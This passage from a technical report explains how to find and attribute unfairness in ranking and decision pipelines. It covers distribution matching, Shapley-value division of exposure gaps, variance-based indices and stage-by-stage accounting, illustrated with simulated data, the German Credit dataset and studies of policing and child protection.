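Wang and colleagues also try a rougher repair, per-group normalisation, because retraining a model would only approximate a perfect match. They subtract the group's average from each score and divide the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. Both groups then have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Even the signal itself may still be unfair, because two distributions can have the same average and standard deviation but different shapes.

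### Two signals with the same bias

Wang and colleagues first tested these repairs on simulated data with 1,000 items in each group. Signal 1 averages 10 in group A and 9 in group B, and signal 2 averages 5 in group A and 4 in group B. In one dataset, the signals are independent. In the other, group B's items that score high on one signal tend to score low on the other. The table gives the exposure gap, which is negative when group B has more exposure.

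| Repaired signals | Independent, matched | Independent, normalised | Anti-correlated, matched | Anti-correlated, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.528 | 0.528 | 0.540 | 0.540 |
| Signal 1 | 0.487 | 0.094 | 0.521 | 0.231 |
| Signal 2 | 0.371 | 0.094 | 0.464 | 0.153 |
| Both | −0.037 | −0.029 | 0.252 | 0.390 |

When the signals are independent, matching signal 1 reduces the gap by 0.042 and matching signal 2 reduces it by 0.157. Matching both changes the gap by 0.565, from 0.528 in favour of group A to 0.037 in favour of group B. The interaction is 0.565 − 0.042 − 0.157 = 0.366, or about 65 percent of the joint effect.

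The interaction is large because the groups start out almost completely separated. If every A item ranked above every B item, the gap would be 0.54, only slightly more than the starting value. As with the six vacancies, repairing one signal leaves group A well ahead on the other.

Signal 2 has almost four times the effect of signal 1, even though the groups are equally far apart on both. The system multiplies the scores, so the effect depends on the proportional difference, which is 25 percent between 4 and 5 but only 11 percent between 9 and 10. Comparing only the gaps would make the two signals look equally important.

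### Why a gap remains after both signals are matched

In the anti-correlated data, a gap of 0.252 remains after both repairs. This is probably because group B's combined scores are less spread out, although Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the loss of symmetry.

A calculation supports this. In group B, the correlation between the signals is −0.71. The signals remain negatively correlated after matching because each item keeps its rank within its group on both signals. The standard deviation of group B's products is then about 66 percent of group A's.

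For two bell curves with the same centre and spreads in that ratio, the exposure formula gives a gap of about 0.23, close to the observed 0.252, even though both curves are symmetric. By Theorem 1, each group would hold half of the top 1,000 places, but group A would hold about 19 of the first 20 and 82 of the first 100.

Neither signal alone is responsible for the remaining gap, since each now has the same distribution in both groups. Johndrow and Lum (2017), in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, point out that repairing variables one at a time does not make their combination independent of group. They instead repair each variable conditional on the ones already repaired. In a ranking system, the analyst would first match click scores across groups, then match satisfaction scores among items with similar repaired click scores. Every combination of scores would then be equally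 common in both groups. Johndrow and Lum applied the method to criminal records from Broward County, Florida. Models trained on the repaired records produced nearly the same distribution of re-arrest predictions for each race, with only slightly lower accuracy.

The order of the signals in a chain affects the diagnosis. The repair to the second signal includes the correction for how the two signals combine, so whichever signal comes second looks more important. *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (2018) avoids choosing an order by extending matching to several variables at once, but a joint repair doesn't separate one signal's contribution from another's.

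### How normalisation can mislead

Normalising both signals in the anti-correlated data leaves a gap of 0.390, compared with 0.153 when only signal 2 is normalised. Wang and colleagues don't explain this, but it may be because their formula multiplies the two signals. Normalised scores are centred on zero, so about half of them are negative, and two negative scores have a positive product. An item with −2 on both signals therefore gets the same final score, 4, as an item with 2 on both.

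Half of the items in group A, where the signals are independent, have two scores with the same sign and therefore a positive product, compared with only a quarter in group B, where the correlation is −0.71. Most of group B lands in the lower part of the list as a side effect of multiplying the scores.

In the independent data, this side effect is the same for both groups, so the gap is close to zero. But about half of the top items in that ranking would be below average on both signals. An analyst who looked only at the fairness measure wouldn't notice that the ranking had become useless.

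The small gaps after normalising one signal are also hard to interpret. The normalised scores run from about −3 to 3 and are multiplied by unrepaired scores that are all positive and vary much less in proportion. The normalised signal therefore determines the order almost alone, so its gap of 0.094 reflects the other signal's loss of influence more than the repair of this one.

Adding normalised scores would avoid the problem with signs, but it would change the system's rule for combining signals. Adding a constant to make all the scores positive before multiplying can change the ranking. Scores of 1 and 10 have a smaller product than scores of 4 and 4 (10 against 16), but a larger one after 10 is added to every score (220 against 196). Distribution matching is safer when scores are multiplied, because it keeps the repaired scores on the signal's original scale.

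### German Credit

Wang and colleagues then tried the procedure on German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 bank customers. They built a score by combining four recorded facts about each person and ranked equal numbers of men and women by it. Men received 61 percent of the exposure, for a gap of 0.216. Wang and colleagues report these results for distribution matching:

| Repaired signals | Exposure gap | Effect of the repair |
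|---|---|---|
| None | 0.216 | – |
| Credit amount | 0.170 | 0.046 |
| Age | 0.173 | 0.043 |
| Number of credits at the bank | 0.197 | 0.019 |
| Number of dependants | 0.191 | 0.026 |
| Amount and age | 0.130 | 0.086 |
| Amount, age and dependants | 0.078 | 0.138 |
| All four | 0.071 | 0.146 |

The four separate effects add up to 0.133, or 92 percent of the joint effect. The sum is this close because the interactions between repairs partly cancel out. Repairing the number of dependants has an effect of 0.026 by itself and 0.052 after amount and age have been repaired. Repairing the number of credits has an effect of 0.019 by itself but only 0.008 after the other three. A signal's contribution therefore depends on which repairs come before it, and methods such as Shapley division deal with this by averaging the contribution over all possible orders.

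The experiment is better evidence of how the procedure behaves than of bias against women. According to the corrected documentation in the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), nobody can recover customers' sex from the data, because single men share a code with women who are not single. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports that many fairness papers nevertheless extracted sex from this variable. The four signals are also facts about customers, not model outputs, and no bank is known to have ranked people by this score.

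The documentation also gives reason to doubt Wang and colleagues' explanation of why the repairs worked so well together. They say most of the signals have bell-shaped distributions, which would suit their theory. But in this dataset the number of dependants has only two possible values, and the number of credits is grouped into a few broad categories.

Such coarse signals cause a problem for distribution matching too. Suppose five people in group B have scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2, while five in group A have 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2. Matching raises one of the four tied B scores to 2. The order of rows in the file may determine which one, and that choice can change the final ranking. An analyst who breaks the ties at random should repeat the matching several times and report how much the effect varies. By contrast, Johndrow and Lum note that when a variable has only two values, a repair based only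 on percentiles treats everyone with the same value alike and so leaves the difference between the groups in place.

### What the analyst needs

A simulated repair requires group labels, both to alter the scores and to measure the disparity. These labels are needed only for the sample under study, so they are easier to get than labels for every live request. *Group-blind optimal transport to group parity and its constrained variants* (2023) describes a repair that works without individual labels. It uses the distribution of scores in each group of the wider population and assumes that the data are an unbiased sample of that population. The analyst would still need at least some labels to check how the repair affected the final ranking.

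The log must contain each signal's score for every candidate, including those that users never saw. If it covers only the ten vacancies on the page, a simulated repair can reorder those ten but cannot bring in an eleventh. The analyst must also know the exact rule for combining the scores and any later reranking rules. To measure the pairwise accuracy gap, the analyst also needs data on which items users wanted, preferably from randomised placements.

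After simulating a repair to a stage such as a retriever, the analyst also has to rerun the later components. Nushi and colleagues reran the language model after each correction to the detector, and sometimes had to collect new corrections for the captions it then produced.

Finally, the analyst has to choose a reference group, whose scores the other group will receive. The repaired signal's gap is zero either way, but the choice can change the final ranking. In this invented example, the site adds two signals together and the analyst repairs one of them, clicks.

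| Vacancy | Click | Satisfaction | Sum | B gets A's click scores | A gets B's click scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 11 | 4 |
| A2 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| B1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 13 | 6 |
| B2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Exposure gap | | | 0.29 in favour of A | 0.11 in favour of B | 0.18 in favour of A |

Group A's click scores are more spread out than group B's, so clicks have more influence on the order when everyone has group A's scores. With group B's scores, satisfaction matters more, which helps A2. Both repairs make the click signal equally fair, but they give different estimates of how much it contributes.

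*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) avoids favouring either group's scores by moving all groups to a "median" distribution between them. That is a reasonable default, but a retrained model might not produce such scores. Running the test with each group as the reference, as well as with the median, is more informative. If the signal with the largest effect changes between these versions, the analyst doesn't yet have grounds for choosing which signal to repair.

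## How can a disparity be divided among signals that interact?

In the simulated data with independent signals, the two separate repairs reduced the exposure gap by 0.042 and 0.157, while the joint repair reduced it by 0.565. An analyst who wants to give each signal a share of the total has to decide what to do with the remaining 0.366, which comes from the interaction.

One way to divide the total is to make the repairs one at a time and credit each signal with the extra reduction it brings. Each signal's share then depends heavily on the order. Signal 1 gets 7 percent of the total if it is repaired first and 72 percent if it is repaired second.

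### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution in 1953 for a similar problem in game theory, where players earn a payoff together and have to divide it. Each player's share is the average of what that player adds over all the orders in which the team could form. In a ranking system, the players are components, and the payoff v(S) is the fall in disparity when the analyst repairs the components in the set S and no others. With K components, the Shapley value of component k is

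$$\phi_k = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{k\}} \frac{|S|!\,(K-|S|-1)!}{K!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{k\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where N is the set of all components and |S| is the number of components in S. The bracket is the extra reduction from repairing k after the components in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly those components come before k in a random order. For three components, it is 1/3 when k comes first, 1/6 for each of the two cases where one other component comes before it, and 1/3 when k comes last.

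With two signals there are only two orders.

| Order of repair | Credit to signal 1 | Credit to signal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Signal 1, then signal 2 | 0.042 | 0.523 |
| Signal 2, then signal 1 | 0.408 | 0.157 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.225 | 0.340 |

These shares were calculated for this report from the gaps that Wang and colleagues published. They add up to 0.565, slightly more than the original gap of 0.528, because the two repairs together push the ranking a little past parity.

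Shapley proved that his formula is the only one with four properties:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the joint effect.
- Symmetry: two components that make the same difference to every set of other components get the same share.
- Null player: a component that never makes a difference gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the payoff is the sum of two payoffs, each share is the sum of the shares in the two separate problems. An analyst who averages the disparity over several countries can therefore average the shares too.

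With two components, the formula always gives each one its separate effect plus half the interaction; that half is 0.183 here. The equal split is a convention about fair division, and nothing in the data establishes it. A share also doesn't predict how much the disparity would fall if only that signal were repaired. Signal 1 has a share of 0.225, but a company that repairs only signal 1 should expect a reduction of 0.042.

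The Shapley value is most useful when repairing one signal at a time is misleading. In the earlier example with six vacancies, repairing either signal alone had no effect, while repairing both reduced the gap by 0.20. The Shapley value assigns 0.10 to each signal, so neither looks harmless.

The analyst should use a signed gap, which is positive when one group has more exposure and negative when the other does. In the earlier example, clicks favoured group A, satisfaction favoured group B, and the combined list was almost even. The signed gap is 0.11 with no repairs, −0.29 with only clicks repaired, 0.29 with only satisfaction repaired, and zero on average with both repaired. The Shapley values are 0.35 for clicks and −0.24 for satisfaction, which shows two large biases in opposite directions. With absolute gaps, the two single repairs look equally harmful, so both signals get the same share,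 about −0.02, and the diagnosis no longer shows the biases.

### Removing a signal and repairing it

Most work on Shapley values in machine learning divides a prediction among a model's features, the facts it receives as input. Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, divide a fairness metric instead. For a set of features S, they keep each person's real values for the features in S and fill in the others from randomly chosen people. If f is the model's prediction, a is the group (0 or 1) and x′ holds the borrowed values, the payoff is in effect

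$$v(S) = \text{average}\big[f(x_S, x'_{\text{rest}}) \mid a=0\big] - \text{average}\big[f(x_S, x'_{\text{rest}}) \mid a=1\big]$$

With all features in S, this is the difference between the groups' average predictions, a measure of demographic parity. With no features in S, everyone's features come from the same pool, so the difference is zero. The shares therefore add up to the model's whole gap.

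Begley and colleagues tested this on Adult, a public census dataset, with a neural network that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They retrained the network with a penalty for using sex. The Shapley value of sex fell to zero, but the values of marital status and relationship (a person's role in the household) rose, because the network used them as substitutes. The gap between men and women barely changed, from 0.193 to 0.184. An engineer can manipulate one feature's Shapley value this way, but the values still add up to the gap, so their sum falls only if the gap does.

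Filling in a feature at random removes its information, whereas a repair leaves a working signal in place. The four vacancies in the first example of a diagnosis, two from large employers (A) and two from small ones (B), show how much this difference can matter. Their click and satisfaction scores were 8 and 1, 6 and 6, 3 and 3, and 2 and 2. The table shows the disparity divided once by deleting signals and once by distribution matching, with ties broken at random.

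| Payoff | Click share | Satisfaction share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in gap when signals are deleted | 0.238 | 0.055 | 0.293 |
| Fall in gap when signals are repaired | 0.231 | 0.172 | 0.403 |

The click signal's share hardly changes, but the satisfaction signal's share triples. Deleting the satisfaction signal leaves a ranking by clicks, in which large employers still hold the top two places. Repairing the satisfaction signal raises the satisfaction score of the small employers' best vacancy from 3 to 6, which is enough to put that vacancy first once the clicks are fair too. The second row is therefore the relevant one for a company that plans to keep its satisfaction model.

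Removal is the natural choice when the company is considering dropping a signal, but it can produce unrealistic cases. If an analyst fills in click scores at random, some vacancies will combine a very low chance of a click with a very high chance of an application, and nobody knows whether the combined ranking makes sense for those vacancies.

### Comparing average attributions

In a 2020 workshop paper, Scott Lundberg proposed a calculation that requires less computation. As *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) describes it, the analyst divides each prediction among the features, then compares each feature's average attribution in the two groups. These differences add up to the gap between the groups' average predictions.

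When a system adds its signals together, an item's attribution for a signal is its score on that signal minus the average score of all items on that signal, so no repeated simulation is needed. In the example with four vacancies, the large employers average 4.5 more on clicks and 1 more on satisfaction, so clicks account for 82 percent of the difference in average total score.

When the system multiplies signals, the attributions also contain interactions. In the four-book example, the average click score and average rating were the same for white and non-white authors, but the product of the two signals averaged 0.06 for white authors and 0.04 for non-white authors. With all four books as the comparison, the Shapley value attributes 0.01 of the 0.02 difference to clicks and 0.01 to ratings. This splits a pure interaction equally between the signals, since neither has a difference in averages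 that a team could remove.

Comparing averages also misses differences in spread. Mougan and colleagues prove that even if every attribution has the same distribution in both groups, the distribution of final scores may differ. In their example, two signals are independent coin tosses worth 0 or 1, and the final score is the first minus the second. Items whose tosses match form one group, and the rest form the other. Within each group, each signal is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so each attribution has the same distribution in both groups. But items with matching tosses always score 0, while the others are equally likely to score 1 or −1. In a ranking, the others would fill the top quarter and the bottom quarter of the list.

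Equal final scores do not imply equal attributions. In an example from Mougan and colleagues, the first signal averages 2 and the second averages −2 in one group, and the two signals swap distributions in the other. Their sum has the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds, even though the model reaches the scores differently. If the analyst measured attributions against the average of everyone, Lundberg's comparison would show differences of 4 and −4, which cancel. If the analyst instead measured each group against its own average, as Mougan and colleagues do, the average attributions would all be zero and only the shapes of the distributions would differ.

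One remedy is to test all the attributions together. If every combination of attributions is equally common in both groups, the final scores must have the same distribution too. The test is to train a second model to guess a person's group from the attributions. Given one person from each of two racial groups in US census data about income, such a model correctly identified which was which 74 percent of the time, where chance would be 50 percent. This shows that the attributions differ between the groups, and the second model's coefficients suggest which features to examine.

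### Signals that overlap

Another problem arises when signals are correlated, because the two common ways to fill in a missing score can divide the credit differently. Suppose two click models produce identical scores for each vacancy, and the site uses only the first model. If the analyst fills in missing scores at random, the first model gets all the credit. If the analyst infers them from the known scores, either click score reveals the other, so each model gets half the credit, even though the second has no effect on the ranking.

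Researchers call the first approach "true to the model" and the second "true to the data". The first is better for deciding what to repair, because changing an unused model would achieve nothing. Mougan and colleagues found almost no difference between the two methods in tests with linear models on four census prediction tasks, but they measured how well attributions revealed a person's group, not whether each feature got a sensible share.

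Even the first method's split is partly arbitrary, because it depends on which models are counted as separate components. In the example of the six vacancies, nothing improved until both signals were fair. Suppose the click score is the combined output of two models, and repairing only one of them also has no effect. There are then three necessary repairs, and each gets a third of the credit. The click models' joint share rises from one half to two thirds, although the ranking is the same. An analyst can avoid this by treating models that do the same job as a single component, but that requires deciding which models to group.

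### First the groups, then the features

*Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) uses the Shapley value first to measure the unfairness and then to explain it. People have to agree on a rule of fairness before applying the method, which is why the title refers to the philosopher John Rawls.

The players in the first step are the groups. Let r be the classifier's rate of correct or favourable decisions for everyone, and r_M and r_W the rates for men and women, each divided by the rate that a random classifier would achieve. The payoff for an empty set of groups is zero. The formula then gives

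$$\phi_M = \tfrac{1}{2}(r + r_M - r_W), \qquad \phi_W = \tfrac{1}{2}(r + r_W - r_M)$$

The two values add up to r, and their difference is r_M − r_W, so they are equal exactly when the groups' rates are equal. The same approach works for several definitions of fairness, including demographic parity and equal error rates.

In the second step, the players are the features. The analyst recalculates φ_M and φ_W for every subset of features and applies the Shapley formula again to divide each group's value among the features. A feature's contribution to the gap is the difference between its shares of φ_M and φ_W.

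Amri-Jouidel and colleagues tried this with four features from the same census data that Begley and colleagues used. They measured the true positive rate, the share of people earning more than $50,000 whom the classifier correctly identified.

| Feature | Men's share | Women's share | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.424 | −0.006 | 0.430 |
| Weekly hours | 0.257 | −0.023 | 0.281 |
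| Years of education | 0.181 | 0.114 | 0.067 |
| Marital status | 0.185 | 0.481 | −0.296 |
| Total | 1.047 | 0.565 | 0.482 |

A random classifier would find half of the high earners, so a gap of 0.482 means the true positive rate was 24 percentage points higher for men. Of the four features, only education has a confidence interval that includes zero.

Marital status narrows the gap here, whereas Begley and colleagues found that it contributed heavily to unfairness. The two studies use different fairness measures, features and models, so they do not contradict each other. But anyone who read only one might reach the wrong conclusion about marital status under the other's measure.

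The table also shows how biases can cancel. The first three features contribute 0.778 in favour of men, and marital status offsets 0.296 of that. If it offset all 0.778, the gap would be zero, but the four contributions would still be large. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues prove that equal contributions for every subset of features require the classifier to be fair on each subset, which is a much stricter condition than fairness with all the features. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* counts cancelling biases as unequal treatment, even though the outcomes are equal.

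As a check, Amri-Jouidel and colleagues applied a standard correction that adjusts the classifier's decisions to equalise error rates. The gap fell to 0.047, which was not statistically significant. No feature contributed more than 0.02, so the small gap was not the result of large contributions cancelling out.

They suggest that the group shares can also guide repairs. If a feature helps men and hurts women, reducing its influence should narrow the gap by making women better off. If it helps both groups but helps men more, reducing its influence would make both worse off. This distinction is important, but the shares are not a reliable way to draw it. Suppose a classifier has one feature, which raises the relative rate by 0.9 for men and 0.1 for women, and the groups are the same size. The overall rise is 0.5, so the women's share is ½(0.5 + 0.1 − 0.9) = −0.15. The feature helps women, but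 their share is negative because the formula subtracts the men's rate. To find out who would gain from a repair, an analyst should divide each group's own rate among the features separately.

For two groups, the first step also does not change the final contributions. Because the Shapley value is additive, dividing each group's value and subtracting the results gives the same contributions as dividing the gap directly. The two-step method is more useful when there are several groups, or when the analyst wants statistical tests at both steps. The tests took about 8 minutes on a 56-core machine, while repeating the calculation on resampled data took well over an hour for each method of division.

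### The cost of trying every combination

An exact Shapley calculation needs the disparity for every combination of repairs, and twenty signals have more than a million combinations. Analysts therefore usually sample random orders for making the repairs. For each order, the analyst measures the disparity before any repair and again after adding each one, so 100 orders need at most 2,100 evaluations. The resulting shares are estimates, and the analyst should report how much they vary from sample to sample.

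Amri-Jouidel and colleagues suggest a faster rule, the Equal Surplus value. It gives each component its separate effect and divides whatever remains equally:

$$\phi_k^{ES} = v(\{k\}) + \frac{v(N) - \sum_j v(\{j\})}{K}$$

For two components, this method gives the same result as the Shapley value. For twenty components, it needs only 22 evaluations: one with no repairs, one for each single repair, and one with all the repairs.

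Despite this saving, the Equal Surplus rule can attribute part of the disparity to a component that has no effect. If the site in the six-vacancy example had a third signal with no influence on the ranking, the Shapley values would be 0.10, 0.10 and 0, while the Equal Surplus rule would give all three signals 0.07. The rules also differ on the census data, where age contributes 0.430 to the gap under the Shapley value and 0.817 under Equal Surplus. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues apply five rules and take a majority vote on which features contribute significantly, but the vote doesn't determine how large each feature's share is.

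### What changes for rankings

A ranking is a list, and the Shapley formula needs a single number for each combination. Chowdhury, Zick and Allan (2024), in *RankSHAP*, solve this by scoring the quality of the list. They show that any score which rewards relevant documents, and rewards placing them higher, can take the form

$$\sum_{j} g(\text{rel}_j)\,h(j)$$

where g increases with the relevance of the document in position j, and h decreases down the list. The Shapley value of this score shows how much each feature contributes to the quality of the search results.

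RankSHAP explains ranking quality, but the signed exposure gap, which measures fairness, has almost the same form. The quality measure becomes exactly that gap when g is replaced with 1 for items in group A and −1 for items in group B, h(j) is set to j^(−w), and the result is divided by the total exposure. The theorem about search quality no longer applies because group membership isn't a kind of relevance. Shapley's own result still applies because it holds for any single-number payoff.

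Using positions also makes the payoff change in jumps. A small change in an item's score may have no effect, but if it moves the item past another, the exposure of both changes. Dividing average scores, as Lundberg's method does, misses these jumps, so it can assign credit to a signal whose differences never change the order. An analyst who cares about exposure should sort the items again for each combination of signals, even though this takes more computation.

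*Detection of Groups with Biased Representation in Ranking* (Li, Moskovitch and Jagadish, 2023) presents an algorithm for finding disadvantaged groups that are not specified in advance. It searches combinations of attributes, such as school and address, for groups with too few members in the top k places. In the paper's running example, 16 students are ranked for a scholarship. Half come from each of two schools, but one school has only one student in the top five. The number of underrepresented groups can grow exponentially with the number of attributes, but it was below 100 in 97.6 percent of the paper's tests.

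Li and colleagues explain a group's low representation by training a regression model to predict each person's rank from the recorded attributes. They average each attribute's Shapley values across the members of the group. They then compare the group's values for the most influential attributes with those of the people at the top.

The method needs a regression model because it assumes no access to the ranking system's workings. This model may rely on attributes that are merely correlated with those the real system uses. An operator with a log of signals can skip the regression model and test the actual scoring rule. The method also averages over the whole group, most of whom may rank far below the top k, so the attributes that explain their low ranks may not be the ones that keep the group's best candidates off the first page.

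### When different organisations own the models

Sometimes one model's output is an input to another, and nobody can inspect both. A bank may use a credit score from one company and a fraud score from another. Attributing the bank's decision to "the credit score" doesn't explain much if the model that produced the score is secret.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, use a method called DeepSHAP to pass attributions back from one model to the next. Each attribution explains the difference between one person and a comparison person, the baseline. Suppose a bank's model scores an applicant 0.5 above the baseline, and the bank attributes 0.3 of that to the applicant's credit score, which is 60 points higher. The bank sends the 0.3 to the company that produced the credit score, which finds that 45 of the 60 points come from the applicant's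 record of paying on time and 15 from the age of the account. The company multiplies each by 0.3/60 and returns attributions of 0.225 and 0.075. The bank learns which facts mattered without seeing the credit model. In practice, the companies repeat this with many baselines and average the results.

Chen and colleagues demonstrated the method on a dataset of home-equity loans, using models they trained to represent the three organisations. The bank's own analysis showed mainly that the fraud and credit scores were important. Passing the attributions back showed that the fraud score depended heavily on the age of the applicant's oldest account, and the credit score on the time since the last missed payment.

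Because the attributions for each pair of people add up to the difference between their final scores, the method can also divide a group disparity. The analyst would pair every applicant from one group with every baseline from the other, and the attributions, averaged over all pairs, would add up to the difference between the groups' average scores. The attributions depend heavily on the choice of baseline. When Chen and colleagues explained a 74-year-old man's predicted risk of death by comparing him with the general population, age and sex were among the main factors. When they compared him with other older men, sex no longer mattered and physical activity mattered more. Comparing small employers' vacancies only with those of other small employers would likewise remove the disparity that the analyst wants to explain.

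All the organisations have to cooperate and use the same baselines. The results are approximations and don't satisfy all the usual axioms, so Chen and colleagues recommend the method more for debugging than for high-stakes decisions. The method can also miss opposite effects that cancel out, which is a particular problem for fairness. If a good payment record adds 45 points and a new account takes away 45, the credit score equals the baseline's, and the method sets both features' attributions for the bank's output to zero.

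### Dividing the variance instead

Sensitivity analysis, a branch of statistics, offers another way to handle interactions. It divides the variance of a result among the inputs that cause it to vary. For component diagnosis, the analyst can treat each repair as a switch that is on or off with equal probability. If D is the disparity and s_k the switch for component k, then

$$I_k = \frac{\text{Var}\big(\text{average of } D \text{ given } s_k\big)}{\text{Var}(D)}$$

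is the first-order index, also called the Sobol index after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. It measures how much of the variance comes from that switch alone, averaging over the other switches. Whatever the first-order indices leave unexplained comes from interactions.

In the independent simulated data, the gap is 0.528 when neither signal is fair, 0.487 when only signal 1 is, 0.371 when only signal 2 is and −0.037 when both are. Making signal 1 fair lowers the gap by 0.225 on average, and making signal 2 fair lowers it by 0.340. With two signals, these average reductions equal the Shapley values. The variance of two equally likely values is the square of half their difference, so each signal's index is the square of half its average reduction, divided by the variance of the four gaps, 0.050. The indices are 25 percent for signal 1 and 58 percent for signal 2, which leaves 17 percent for the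 interaction.

This method reports the interaction as a separate figure, so the analyst doesn't have to decide how to share it. A large figure is a warning that no list of individual contributions will predict the effect of a single repair well. But squaring the effects removes their direction. In the example where clicks favoured group A and satisfaction favoured group B, the indices are 67 and 31 percent, and they would be unchanged if satisfaction had favoured group A by the same amount instead.

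## How is unfairness located when one stage filters what the next stage sees?

When a retriever and a ranker run in sequence, an item reaches the user only if it gets through both. The simplest way to locate a disparity is to compare how often each group's items get through each stage. This requires only counts, so the analyst doesn't have to rerun any models.

### Stage-by-stage accounting

Suppose a job site's retriever keeps 50 percent of large employers' vacancies and 40 percent of small employers'. The ranker then puts 50 percent of the large employers' remaining vacancies and 45 percent of the small employers' on the page.

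| Stage | Large employers | Small employers | Ratio | Share of disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 50% | 40% | 0.80 | 68% |
| Ranker | 50% | 45% | 0.90 | 32% |
| Both | 25% | 18% | 0.72 | 100% |

The ratios multiply, since 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so their logarithms add up. If r_k is the ratio at stage k and R is the overall ratio, then

$$\text{share of stage } k = \frac{\log r_k}{\log R}$$

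Here log 0.8 is −0.223 and log 0.9 is −0.105, so the retriever accounts for 68 percent of the total.

In percentage points, the disparity is 7, and each stage's share of it depends on which stage the company equalises first. Equalising the retriever removes 4.5 points if the company does it first and 5 points if it has already equalised the ranker. The Shapley value is the average of these figures, 4.75 points. That is also 68 percent of the total, although the two methods don't always agree this closely.

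### The product rule and its conditions

Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Pipelines*, prove a version of this rule for a company that interviews some applicants and hires some of those it interviews. They count only applicants who are qualified for the job, and they assume that:

1. a qualified minority applicant is at least 1 + ε times as likely to get an interview as a qualified majority applicant;
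2. among qualified applicants who get an interview, a minority applicant is at least 1 + δ times as likely to get an offer;
3. nobody gets an offer without an interview.

A qualified minority applicant is then at least (1 + ε)(1 + δ) times as likely to be hired. For the job site, ε = −0.2 and δ = −0.1.

In their example, 90 majority and 10 minority applicants compete for 20 interviews and 2 jobs, and the same share of each group is qualified. If the company makes minority applicants three times as likely to get an interview, it interviews 15 majority and 5 minority applicants and hires 1.5 and 0.5 on average. If it instead makes them three times as likely to get an offer after an interview, it interviews 18 and 2 but again hires 1.5 and 0.5. A disparity can therefore be corrected at a different stage from the one that causes it. The job site could bring both groups to 25 percent without changing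 its retriever, by showing 62.5 percent of the small employers' remaining vacancies.

The first condition is the hardest to meet, because it requires judging the interview stage by who could do the job, while the people who choose interviewees may see only résumés. Suppose 100 people in each group could do the job, but 90 in the majority and 60 in the minority have a good résumé, perhaps because fewer minority applicants had help writing one. The company interviews everyone with a good résumé and hires half of the interviewees from each group. Each stage treats the groups alike by its own standard, yet the company hires 45 percent of capable majority applicants and only 30 percent of capable minority applicants. A job site has the same problem if it judges its retriever by clicks and its final list by applications.

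### Survivors are a selected group

An accounting of unfairness by stage describes what happened, but it may not reliably predict the effect of a repair. If the retriever filters one group's items more strictly, that group's surviving items are likely to be better than average, which makes the ranker look fairer than it is.

In this invented example, there are 50 strong and 50 ordinary vacancies from large employers, and the same numbers from small employers. The retriever keeps all the large employers' vacancies but only the strong ones from small employers. The ranker is also biased. It shows 80 percent of strong and 20 percent of ordinary vacancies from large employers, compared with 60 and 10 percent from small employers.

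| | Large employers | Small employers | Small, retriever repaired | Small, ranker repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacancies kept by the retriever | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Strong vacancies shown | 40 | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Ordinary vacancies shown | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Share of kept vacancies shown | 50% | 60% | 35% | 80% |
| Share of all vacancies shown | 50% | 30% | 35% | 40% |

The ranker shows 60 percent of the small employers' vacancies that reach it and 50 percent of the large employers', so it seems to favour small employers. The accounting attributes 136 percent of the disparity to the retriever and −36 percent to the ranker. But repairing the retriever narrows the gap only from 20 points to 15, because the ranker rejects most of the ordinary vacancies that then reach it. Repairing the ranker narrows the gap to 10.

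The example assumes the ranker judges each vacancy separately. If the page has a fixed number of places, the added vacancies also compete with those already there, so the large employers' figures change too.

Comparing only vacancies of similar quality would reveal the ranker's bias, if the analyst can measure quality. Policing researchers often cannot make such a comparison because police records omit people whom officers saw but did not investigate. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, show that if officers discriminate in choosing whom to investigate, the usual analysis of these records can severely underestimate later discrimination or hide it completely. Leavitt, Bowers and Miratrix (2026) add that even unbiased stops are not enough to infer discrimination in the use of force. Within a given patrol context, every encounter must also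 have the same chance of involving a minority civilian.

Ignoring an earlier stage's filtering can cause a large error. *Selection Bias and Racial Disparities in Police Use of Force*, a study of arrests in Chicago and Seattle, uses differences in how readily officers make arrests to estimate who was at risk of arrest. Black civilians were 56 percent of those arrested but only about 49 percent of those at risk, and correcting for this difference doubled the measured disparity. The operator of a ranking system has an advantage over such a study because the system's index lists every item the retriever rejected.

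### A two-stage system with real decisions

*Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much each of two stages of child protection in Michigan contributes to a disparity. Screeners answer calls about suspected abuse or neglect and decide which ones to pass on to investigators, who then decide whether to place the child in foster care. The data cover more than 200,000 allegations.

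Baron and colleagues compare Black and white children with the same potential for further maltreatment at home. Screeners passed on calls about Black children at an 8 percent higher rate than calls about white children, and investigators placed Black children in foster care at a 50 percent higher rate. Overall, a call about a Black child was 55 percent more likely to end in foster care. Baron and colleagues attribute 13 to 19 percent of this disparity to the screeners, depending on the order of the calculation, and the rest to the investigators. Applying the logarithm rule to the two published rates puts the screeners' share at about 16 percent.

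Nobody can observe what would have happened at home to a child who was taken into care. Baron and colleagues address this by comparing screeners. Each call goes to the screener who has waited longest, so the choice of screener is close to random. For screeners whose calls hardly ever lead to foster care, nearly all the children's later outcomes at home are known. These children should resemble all reported children, so their outcomes show the average risk in each racial group. No screener has a placement rate of exactly zero, so the researchers extrapolate from those with the lowest rates.

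### When the ranker cannot make up for the retriever

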